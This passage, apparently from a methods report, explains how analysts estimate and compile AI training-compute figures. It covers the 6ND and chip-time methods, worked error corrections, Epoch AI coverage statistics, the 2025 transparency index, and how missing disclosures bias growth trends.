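Faulty questions usually have the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of the problems in a coding benchmark come with tests that reject every correct solution. A model family that improves from solving half of all problems to solving 90% will appear to improve from 45% to 81%. A model can't legitimately score above 90%, so progress near the top doesn't show up in the scores. A score of 95% would suggest that the model had memorized the flawed answers.

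If Epoch AI removes unstable tests from a benchmark, as gu-log describes, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In the example above, comparing the old score of 45% with a score of 90% on the repaired benchmark would show a gain of 45 points, when the real gain was 40. Correcting this requires running the old models again on the repaired benchmark, which is impossible if their developers have withdrawn them.

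### Cleaning rules in a computer vision study

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended Thompson and colleagues' collection to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute and data. They did not have to combine different benchmarks, because all 124 of their models have ImageNet scores, but they still needed rules about which results to use.

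They took at most three of the top models from each paper. They do not explain this limit, but it makes statistical sense. Models from one paper usually share code, data and training methods, so ten of them contain less information than ten from different teams. Without a limit, a paper with a long results table could dominate the fit. However, taking only the top models is most likely to exclude the small, low-compute versions, which would help to show how much accuracy the same methods achieve with less compute.

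Erdil and Besiroglu also excluded re-implementations, in which researchers rebuild and retrain an earlier model. They considered the reported performance unreliable and worried that newer software libraries might give an old design an unrecorded advantage. The first reason seems stronger. They say they estimated compute from the architecture, the dataset size and the number of passes through the data, so a faster library would shorten training without changing the estimate.

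Re-implementations are also hard to date. If someone retrains a 2015 design with 2021 methods, neither year is quite right, and entering 2015 would make early algorithms look better than they were. Hernandez and Brown, however, deliberately re-implemented 15 popular open-source models in 2020. This makes conditions more consistent, but it requires working code and enough compute to train every model again.

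Finally, Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models that used architecture search, where software tries many designs and keeps the best. They expected such models to improve with scale differently from the others. Excluding them also avoids having to decide whether their training compute should include the designs that the software rejected.

### How often extraction goes wrong

Published error rates are scarce, especially for manual work. Even a carefully checked table can mislead someone who copies it. Thompson and colleagues' summary lists the best ImageNet result as 88.4/98.7, meaning that the model's first guess was right 88.4% of the time and one of its first five was right 98.7% of the time. Under the same heading, it gives 99.3/93.60 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two smaller image benchmarks. The second number is lower than the first, which is impossible if it counts five guesses instead of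 one, so these are almost certainly single scores on the two benchmarks. A program that reads each cell literally may miss this, though a person may notice it.

Epoch AI uses a language model to record the number format in which developers trained their models, which affects how fast a chip can run. It made errors on about eight of 192 test models, or 4%, which is consistent with a true error rate of roughly 2% to 8%. The error rate for benchmark scores could be considerably higher, because choosing a format from a short list is easier than finding the right score in a crowded results table, where the language model has to match the AI model, metric and settings at once.

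Even a low error rate can badly distort a count of something rare. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify whether scientific papers citing an AI model only mentioned it, used it, or customized it through further training. Without correction, the labels would have overstated adoption (use and customization together) by 22% and customization alone by 124%.

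The language model mislabelled few background mentions, 2.8% as use and 1.8% as customization. But one wrong label was enough to misclassify a whole paper, and background mentions far outnumbered customizations. If the errors are independent, a paper with ten background mentions has a 38% chance of at least one wrong label. Trišović and colleagues labelled samples by hand to estimate the number of false positives, then subtracted that estimate from their totals.

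The same thing could happen to anyone who uses software to count models above a regulatory threshold. If the software wrongly labels 1% of 3,000 small models as above the threshold, it adds 30 models to the count, which could be a lot compared with the real total.

Missing data can also be an extraction error. Trišović and colleagues at first found no reference data for 62% of open-access papers in Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers. They built their own program to fill the gap, then discovered that the data had existed all along. A bug sometimes caused requests for 200 or more papers at once to return incomplete results.

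A single mistake distorts a trend more when the dataset is small. Suppose someone compiling a chart of parameter counts writes "billion" instead of "million" for the newest model, an error of three orders of magnitude. With 100 models spread evenly over ten years, the fitted slope rises by about 0.02 orders of magnitude a year, so growth of 4 times a year looks like 4.2. With ten models, the slope rises by 0.15 and growth looks like 5.6 times a year.

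## Calculating training compute that a paper does not state

Many developers publish a model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the training time, but not the training compute in FLOP. People compiling a dataset then have to calculate it, mostly with two methods that Amodei and Hernandez described in 2018. One counts the operations that the training required, and the other starts from the number of operations the chips could have performed in the training time. Where a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores.

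### Counting the operations

The general formula for operation counting is

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × 3 × training examples × epochs

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. It takes about two operations for each connection, because the model multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. In a typical language model, this is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

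The factor of 3 covers the backward pass as well as the forward pass. After the forward pass, the training software works back through the layers. For each layer, it calculates how each weight affected the error, which it uses to adjust the weight, and how each input affected the error, which it uses to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as many, and the two passes together take about three times as many as the forward pass alone.

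For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula becomes

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. For Llama 2-70B, that gives

6 × 70e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP

The multiplier of 3 is an approximation. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass errors back to, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass. If the software updates the weights after every few examples, the updates add enough compute that the multiplier can reach 4. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses 3 in the main text and 3.5 in an appendix on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. This 17% difference rarely matters.

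The formula 6ND also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention layers, which involves no parameters. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on modelling single cells, gives this work as 4S²d FLOP per layer in a forward pass, or 4Sd per token, for a sequence of S tokens and a model of width d. A standard Transformer layer has about 12d² parameters and so needs about 24d² FLOP per token for everything else. The omitted work is therefore about S/(6d) of the work the formula counts.

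The shortcut leaves out attention, which accounts for 8% of the compute for a model of width 8,192 trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ignored attention in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, because it typically came to less than 10% of the total. But attention doubles the compute when sequences are six times as long as the model is wide, so the shortcut is unreliable for models that do much of their training on very long sequences.

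### Working from chip time

The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute = chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Training runs fall well short of it because the chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak speed that a run achieves.

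From Meta's figure of 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI calculates

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84e12 FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.7e23 FLOP

The close agreement with 8.4e23 depends on the assumed utilization of 0.40. At 0.30 the answer would be 5.8e23, and at 0.50 it would be 9.7e23. Working backward from the operation count gives a utilization of 0.43, which is believable, so Meta's chip-hours, parameters and tokens are consistent with each other. This consistency is enough to rule out a tenfold error but not a 20% one, even though the two methods differ by only 9%.

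Epoch AI's row for the model gives a utilization of 0.419, which seems to have been calculated rather than measured. Dividing 8.1e23 FLOP by the maximum number of operations the chips could have done in the training time gives the same number.

Epoch AI has a utilization figure of this kind for only 63 of the 3,731 models it lists, so compilers usually have to guess. Its current guide gives 30–50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. The older article suggests 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but the figures it collects vary much more: 25% for GPT-3, 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and 30% to 75% in Epoch AI's own experiments on single chips. It also cites a subjective estimate of 10% for developers who make little effort to optimize.

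Even a measured utilization can give a misleading estimate of training compute. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reports 163 trillion FLOP/s per A100 chip, or 52% of the peak, for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips. It estimates that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. Multiplying the number of chips, the speed per chip and the training time gives 3.6e24 FLOP, but 6ND gives only 2.7e24.

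The extra third is mostly a second forward pass. To save memory, the software discards intermediate results and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them, so it does the work of four forward passes instead of three. Epoch AI therefore has separate columns for hardware utilization, which includes the repeated work and is 52% here, and model utilization, which excludes it and is about 39%. Training compute estimates should use the lower figure.

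Utilization also seems to be improving. In one trend analysis, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for 22 models and found that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. If so, assuming 30% for every year would understate the training compute of newer models relative to older ones.

ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much a compiler may have to guess. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took "roughly 2500 V100-days", and Epoch AI turned this into

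2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125e12 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1e21 FLOP

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 2,500 V100-days | OpenAI, as a rough figure |
| Number format | 16-bit | guess, based on the year and the developer |
| Version of the V100 | the one for data centres | guess, with little effect on the result |
| Peak speed | 125 trillion FLOP/s | NVIDIA's data sheet, given the two guesses above |
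| Utilization | 0.30 | guess |

The number format matters most, because chips are much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. In Epoch AI's averages for the chips used in papers from 2018 to 2021, peak speed was 6 to 12 times higher for 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI used 32-bit numbers, the estimate of 8.1e21 could be several times too high.

Epoch AI's guess is probably right, since a company paying for 2,500 chip-days has good reason to use the faster number format. The format is harder to guess for academic work. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students, and most made no active effort to optimize their training, so their format depends on their software's default setting that year.

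If a paper does not name the chip, the older article recommends using the average peak speed for the year, from a table based on 35 publications. The 16-bit average for 2019 is 420 trillion FLOP/s, more than three times the peak of a V100. Using that average for a model trained on V100s would overstate the compute by the same factor.

### Two answers for the large Transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) reports training compute of 2.3e19 FLOP for the larger of its two translation models. Epoch AI uses the same model as its worked example of operation counting and gets 7.0e18 FLOP, which is lower by a factor of 3.3.

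Part of the gap is a mistake in Epoch AI's example. Its formula for the forward pass of one attention layer, per token, is

2 × H × (W × (2D + N) + L × (D + N) + N × M)

Here H is the number of parallel parts in the layer (16), W is the number of inputs each part receives, D and N are sizes inside each part (both 64), L is the average sequence length (20) and M is the width of the output (1,024). Epoch AI sets W to 64 instead of 1,024, the same mistake as in its parameter count. Correcting this raises the layer's compute from 2.6 million to 8.5 million FLOP. Code published with *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) uses the full width and also gives 8.5 million FLOP for this layer.

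The model has 18 attention layers, so the total rises from 7.0e18 to 9.3e18. Epoch AI also assumed a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, whereas Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 for English–German. Correcting this raises the total to 9.7e18.

With the full width, a single embedding table and 37,000 tokens, the model has 214 million parameters, close to the 213 million that Vaswani and colleagues report. The match is slightly closer than it was before the corrections. The extra embedding tables had offset the width error in the parameter count but not in the compute estimate, because looking up an embedding counts as zero FLOP. Checking the parameter count would therefore not have revealed that the compute estimate was too low.

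The rest of the gap comes from the hardware estimate. Vaswani and colleagues trained the model for 3.5 days on eight P100 chips:

8 chips × 3.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.5e12 FLOP/s = 2.3e19 FLOP

The 9.5 trillion FLOP/s given as the chip's estimated sustained speed is close to its rated peak. Assuming 30–50% utilization would lower the result to between 6.9e18 and 1.1e19 FLOP, a range that includes the corrected count.

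| Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's operation count | 7.0e18 |
| With the full input width | 9.3e18 |
| With the full input width and 37,000 tokens | 9.7e18 |
| Vaswani and colleagues' hardware estimate | 2.3e19 |
| The same estimate at 30–50% utilization | 6.9e18 to 1.1e19 |

The best estimate is therefore about 1e19. Epoch AI's general rule is to enter the developers' reported figure if there is one, but here that figure is further from the best estimate than Epoch AI's flawed calculation.

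Comparing methods would not have helped much in catching this error. At 30% utilization, the hardware method gives 6.9e18, which nearly matches Epoch AI's incorrect figure of 7.0e18.

Another wrong calculation comes close to the published 2.3e19. Each training batch had about 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language, which makes 15 billion tokens over 300,000 batches. Multiplying 6 × 213 million × 15 billion gives 1.9e19. This is twice what it should be, because each token passes through only half of the model. Source tokens pass through the encoder, which processes the input, and target tokens through the decoder, which generates the output. Brown and colleagues make the same correction for T5, a later Google model with this two-part design.

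Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two methods to check the compute a developer declares. The comparison could expose a tenfold understatement, but not a developer that declares 40% less compute than a legal threshold and actually used slightly more than the threshold.

### Common errors and their size

| Error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Assuming the wrong number format | about 4 times for MedBERT, and possibly more |
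| Counting a multiplication and addition as one operation | 2 times too low |
| Using all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | 10.7 times too high for Qwen3 235B-A22B |
| Using all the parameters of an encoder-decoder model for every token | 2 times too high |
| Assuming 30% utilization when the true figure is 50% | 1.7 times too low |
| Overlooking repeated passes through the data | too low by the number of passes |
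| Treating a petaflop/s-day as 1e20 FLOP | 16% too high |

MedBERT, a model for medical records, was trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not state the number format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that make 16-bit calculation fast. Guessing the format wrong affects only the hardware method, because operation counting does not use the chip's speed. Epoch AI counts each operation equally, whatever its format.

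Operation counts can differ because a chip can do a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Some authors and measuring tools count that instruction as one operation. NVIDIA appears to count it as two in its peak speeds, so Epoch AI does too. Anyone who copies a number of "multiply-adds" into a FLOP column therefore records half the model's compute.

Repeated data can cause the largest error in the table. The English–German dataset for the large Transformer has about 4.5 million sentence pairs. At Epoch AI's average of 20 tokens a sentence, that is 90 million tokens in each language. Training processed 7.5 billion in each language, so the model went through the data about 80 times. An estimate based on the dataset's size and a single pass would be about 80 times too low. Epoch AI records the number of passes for only 22% of the models it tracks. If a paper gives both the batch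 size and the number of training steps, multiplying them gives the total amount of data processed, including repeats.

The last line of the table covers the petaflop/s-day, a unit that some developers use instead of FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. Epoch AI's older article rounds this to 1e20.

Image models need particular care. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so one weight can serve thousands of connections, and 2 FLOP per parameter is far too low. The compiler has to count connections. The cost of a convolutional layer is approximately

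2 × K² × H × W × C × D / S²

where K is the width of the filter, H and W are the height and width of the image, C is the number of channels (such as colours), D is the number of filters and S is the step between positions. This is the formula in the older article's table. In the current guide, Epoch AI gives H² × W² in place of K² × H × W, which is wrong.

A worked example in the older article, with 400 by 400 pixel images and 5 by 5 filters, contains the same mistake. It overestimates the convolutional layer's compute by a factor of 6,400 and puts the whole training run at 7.9e18 FLOP instead of about 1.1e16, roughly 700 times too high. An error that large in a real entry would probably stand out on a chart of compute over time, so it is unlikely that many have gone unnoticed, but an error of two or three times would not stand out.

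### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each model a grade that represents a 90% interval:

| Grade | Interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | the developer reported the details, or only the utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10 times either way | an important detail such as the number format is unknown, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | the estimate rests mostly on plausible ranges for training time and hardware, as with GPT-4 |

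If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 2 of the true value. That is often too imprecise to show which side of a legal threshold a model is on. For example, a "Confident" estimate of 5e24 FLOP has an interval from 1.7e24 to 1.5e25 FLOP, so the model could be above the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP. The top of the interval for a "Speculative" estimate is almost 1,000 times the bottom.

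Because the grade covers only the figures that are present, a row can be "Confident" and have no compute figure.

These intervals are Epoch AI's judgement of how uncertain the inputs are, not error rates measured against known answers. The closest thing to such a test is in the older article, where Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models and got estimates that differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. Sevilla and colleagues rounded this up to a factor of 2 and randomly varied each compute estimate by up to that factor in either direction when they calculated the uncertainty of their trends.

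A factor of 2 is probably optimistic for the dataset as a whole. Compilers can compare the methods only when a developer has described the architecture, the data and the hardware, so the comparison leaves out the models with the poorest documentation. The methods can also share an error. If a developer leaves a phase of training out of both the token count and the chip-hours, the two estimates will agree on a figure that is too low.

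### What training compute leaves out

Researchers usually train many versions of a model before they settle on the final design. Epoch AI recommends leaving these earlier versions, failed runs and small experiments out of the compute estimate, partly because someone who wants to reproduce the model needs only the final recipe, and partly because papers seldom report them.

Compute for post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, is often missing too. Epoch AI's column for fine-tuning compute has entries for 260 models, or 7% of the database. Compute is especially hard to estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Operation counting requires the number of tokens the model generated, including those in failed attempts. The hardware method requires a utilization figure, and chips usually run less efficiently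 when generating text than when training on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a utilization range for reinforcement learning of 5–20% in its main text and 1–10% in its appendix.

Generating synthetic data with one model can take more compute than training another model on it. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, but the generating model may be much larger than the one being trained. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates all the training text for a 7-billion-parameter model. Each token takes 1.4e11 FLOP to generate and 4.2e10 FLOP to train on, so an estimate that counts only training would include 23% of the total.

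Erben and colleagues propose that regulators count all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines count compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A model could therefore exceed the EU threshold by the Commission's count but fall below it in a dataset that records only pretraining compute.

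Companies rarely disclose enough to show how much compute they use outside final training runs. Two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did so when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the two companies' reported spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training their released models, then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

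| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Total spending was about 10 times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, 8 times at Z.ai and 4 times at MiniMax. Denain and Wu matched each Chinese company's spending to models released a quarter later, because a company pays for research some months before a release.

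They estimated the cost of the final runs by using the hardware method in reverse. They divided each model's FLOP by the speed of NVIDIA's H800 chip times an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price. For pretraining, they assumed a utilization of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under these assumptions, a run of 1e24 FLOP could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

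MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which they call a lower bound because they could not remove the research on Hailuo from the total. Z.ai's share could be too high, since its reported spending covers payments to outside computing services but not the use of its own equipment.

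These shares measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of debugging, failed jobs and idle time between tests. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the FLOP, although they took 9.6% of the spending.

All three companies used most of their research compute for something other than final runs, and errors of the size described here are unlikely to reverse that result. The differences between the companies are much less certain. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share for final runs, because they can copy what works and do fewer experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. One period for each of three companies is too little data to tell whether the share is rising or falling, so growth in final-run compute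 may not match growth in total research compute.

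## How much training compute goes unreported, and what the gaps do to a trend

Many developers publish too little for an outsider to estimate training compute by either operation counting or the hardware method. If the missing figures are spread evenly across years and model sizes, a fitted trend is less precise but not biased. If the largest models start to drop out of the data, true growth of 4 times a year can appear as 2.4 times a year.

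### What papers left out in 2020

Thompson and colleagues recorded how many of the models in their 2020 study were reported in enough detail to calculate the computing power involved. They looked for computation per pass, which is the number of operations a network performs on one input, and hardware burden, which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time.

| Benchmark | Models | Computation per pass | Hardware burden | Both | At least one |
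|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image recognition) | 166 | 62 | 43 | 35 | 70 (42%) |
| MS COCO (finding objects in images) | 95 | 27 | 33 | 11 | 49 (52%) |
| SQuAD 1.1 (question answering) | 60 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 18 (30%) |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in text) | 40 | 5 | 13 | 3 | 15 (38%) |
| WMT 2014 English–French (translation) | 33 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 18 (55%) |
| WMT 2014 English–German (translation) | 42 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 15 (36%) |
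| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 91 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3%) |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 66 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| SWB Hub500 (speech recognition) | 16 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 (63%) |

Of the 609 entries, 201 (33%) had at least one of the two figures, and neither is a full estimate of training compute. Computation per pass leaves out the amount of training, and hardware burden leaves out utilization. Thompson and colleagues also used each chip's 32-bit speed as their standard, which understates the compute of models trained with 16-bit numbers.

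They had to drop CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and speech recognition from the analysis. Speech recognition had the highest share of models with a hardware figure, but that was only six of 16. They kept CoNLL 2003, where 13 models had a hardware figure. English–German translation also had 13, but those models used such similar amounts of computing power that no clear relationship with performance emerged. Only ImageNet had enough data to analyze computation per pass.

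The search began with 1,058 papers and produced at most 131 hardware figures for the six remaining benchmarks. One of the two ImageNet analyses could draw on 62 models and the other on 43, with 35 in common, so a difference between their results may come partly from the different samples.

Most of these gaps probably came from neglect rather than secrecy, even though machine-learning conferences had begun to give authors checklists of experimental details to report. CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so training on them can take little compute, and researchers may not have seen much reason to report it.

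### Coverage in Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI gives the number of models with an entry in each column of its database, out of 3,731. These are the columns that matter most for training compute:

| Column | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Epochs | 809 | 22% |
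| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Batch size | 251 | 7% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

The 38% includes figures that Epoch AI calculated, so the share of developers who stated a total must be lower. The 3,731 models include some that Epoch AI came across during research on other subjects, such as AI for biology, but compute figures may be more common among the notable models, which Epoch AI recommends for data analysis.

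The hardware method needs three facts about each model. Training time is known for the fewest models, 558, so the method can account for at most 558 compute figures. The others, at least 871, must come from a total the developer stated, a count of operations, a figure for chip-hours, or an estimate from benchmark scores.

Some entries are blank even though the developer published vague details about training. Epoch AI mentions developers who give only "months" of training time or "trillions" of data points. "Months" could mean two or ten, and "trillions" could mean two or twenty, so a compute estimate based on either could be several times too high or too low.

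These counts combine models from every year, so they can't be used to tell whether coverage has changed over time. A database with compute figures for 60% of older models and 20% of newer ones could have the same overall coverage as one with a constant share, but only the first would be likely to distort a trend.

### What 13 companies disclosed in 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates how much companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use.

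Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then reply, correct the record or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. When Stanford HAI announced the fall from 58 to 40 in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), it cautioned that the criteria had changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 from older ones, often making them stricter, and added 55.

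The way companies entered the index also changed, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). In 2024, the team asked 19 companies to submit reports about themselves, and 14 (74%) did. In 2025, only 7 of 23 (30%) agreed, and the team then wrote reports on six other companies from public information.

The seven companies that submitted reports in 2025 averaged 54, only about 4 points below the earlier average of 58 for participating companies. The six that did not submit reports averaged 25, and including them accounts for most of the drop in the overall average.

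The decline in transparency may still be real, because refusing to submit a report can be part of it. Mistral scored 55 in 2024, when it submitted a report, and 18 in 2025, when it did not. The 2024 average probably overstated the industry's transparency, since the companies that disclosed the least had the most reason not to take part.

One drop in disclosure does not depend on the scoring rules. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training its model with 6.00e23 FLOP. It gave no compute figure in 2025, although it still had the third-highest score in the index.

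Nine of the indicators cover compute: the compute used in the final training run, the compute including experiments, training time, hardware, the hardware provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use and the division of compute among teams. The last column of the table shows whether the company disclosed both the model's size and the size of its training data, the inputs for operation counting.

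| Company and model | Total score | Compute indicators met (of 9) | Model and data size disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 4 | yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | model only |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | yes |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | no |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | no |
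| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | no |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | no |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | no |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | no |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | no |

Only IBM and Writer stated the compute used in the final run. The only compute indicator that most companies met was naming the provider, which helps little in estimating FLOP. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI met no other compute indicator.

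Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute even when its developer has a low compute score. Alibaba met only one compute indicator, but it published the size of Qwen 3 and its training data, so a compiler can use 6ND. The same is true of DeepSeek and Meta. Counting IBM and Writer, five of the 13 models have enough published detail for operation counting. The other eight include the models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

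Compute disclosure differs little between established technology firms and startups. Wan and colleagues found that, excluding the indicator for the provider, established firms met 19% of the compute indicators and startups met 21%. But each average depends heavily on one company. IBM earned 8 of the 9 points among the established firms, and Writer earned 8 of the 12 among the startups.

### Why developers stopped publishing

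In March 2023, OpenAI openly withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), published that October, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, said that companies were becoming less transparent. The article gave the example of OpenAI, which had said plainly that it would not be transparent.

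Wan and colleagues also point to competition. Companies have invested so heavily in computing infrastructure that they may see it as their main advantage and keep the details secret. Copyright lawsuits give them a separate reason to say little about training data. These explanations are the researchers' interpretation, not something the companies told them.

The companies that declined to take part in the index gave other reasons. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build on a model.

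Compute figures are sometimes missing because a developer publishes its technical report late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI, Meta published no report for Llama 4, and Google took so long to publish one for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it was keeping its public commitments.

Companies can disclose their resources despite these pressures. IBM met all 34 indicators on resources, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. But the reason a company doesn't report compute affects which models are missing from the data. A team too busy to write a report could leave out a model of any size, whereas a company protecting a competitive advantage has the most reason to withhold details about its most advanced model.

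### When missing figures bias a trend

The usual way to fit a trend to incomplete data is complete-case analysis, which uses only the models whose needed figures are all known. Whether this gives the right answer depends on why figures are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

**Missing completely at random** means that the chance of a compute figure being missing has nothing to do with the model. Suppose a software bug deletes the compute figures from random rows. The remaining models still give an unbiased but less precise trend. If 38% of the figures remain, the standard error of the slope is about 1.6 times what it would be with all of them.

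Compute figures are what is confusingly called **missing at random** when the chance of a gap depends on facts that the compiler knows, such as the year or the type of developer. Among models that are alike in those respects, the chance of a gap does not depend on compute.

In a hypothetical year, 50 academic models average 21.0 on the log₁₀ FLOP scale and 50 company models average 24.0, so the true average is 22.5. If 40% of the academic models and 80% of the company models have compute figures, the dataset contains 20 academic models and 40 company models, and their average is 23.0. The compiler can correct this by averaging each group separately and giving both averages the same weight, which gives 22.5.

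Compute figures are **missing not at random** when the chance that a figure goes unreported depends on the figure itself, even among models that otherwise look alike. For example, a company may publish the compute of its small models and withhold that of its largest. Giving more weight to the company's published models would not correct for this, because they are smaller than the ones it withheld.

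Recent gaps in compute reporting at the frontier do not seem random. Wan and colleagues report that the models that used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, come from the developers that disclose the least about it. This evidence is somewhat circular, since compute estimates are least certain for secretive developers, but the difference in scale is too large for that to matter much.

Training compute varies widely between models. IBM put the cost of the final pretraining run for its Granite 3 8B model at $2 million. At the prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers, that would buy between 4e23 and 2e24 FLOP. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, at least 250 times as much as the Granite run.

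Mistral and Midjourney also met none of the compute indicators, so size is not the only factor. Perhaps secrecy is a company-wide policy that does not vary with the size of each model. The gaps would then depend on the developer, which is known, but the compiler could correct for them by weighting only if each kind of developer had disclosed figures for at least a few models. If every company at the frontier withholds its figures, the compiler has no frontier models to give more weight to.

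A dataset alone cannot show whether the missing compute figures are larger than the known ones, because that comparison requires the missing figures. Whoever compiles the dataset has to rely on outside evidence, such as estimates of how many chips a company owns.

Gaps can also occur at both ends of the scale. Academic groups may not bother to report compute for cheap models, while companies may refuse to report it for very expensive ones. The average compute of the remaining models could then be about right, but they would show too little variation, and any trend in the largest models would still be too low.

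### A vanishing frontier

Suppose the training compute of each year's largest model grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a factor of about 4. In the fifth and sixth years, the leading developers don't disclose their compute, and the largest models with known figures use a tenth as much as the true leaders.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (log₁₀ FLOP) | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
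| Largest disclosed model | 24.0 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 26.0 |

The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the year, y is the log of compute, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. For the disclosed models, this gives 6.5 / 17.5 = 0.37 OOM a year. Compute appears to grow 2.4 times a year instead of 4.0, and to double every 9.7 months instead of every 6.

The error grows when someone uses the line for a forecast. Three years after the last data point, the true trend reaches 28.8 and the fitted line reaches 27.2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 39.

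A top-5 rule distorts the trend because it replaces the missing models with smaller ones instead of leaving the year blank. If the analyst left the last two years blank, the first four would give the correct slope of 0.6, but the shorter series could not show whether growth has slowed since.

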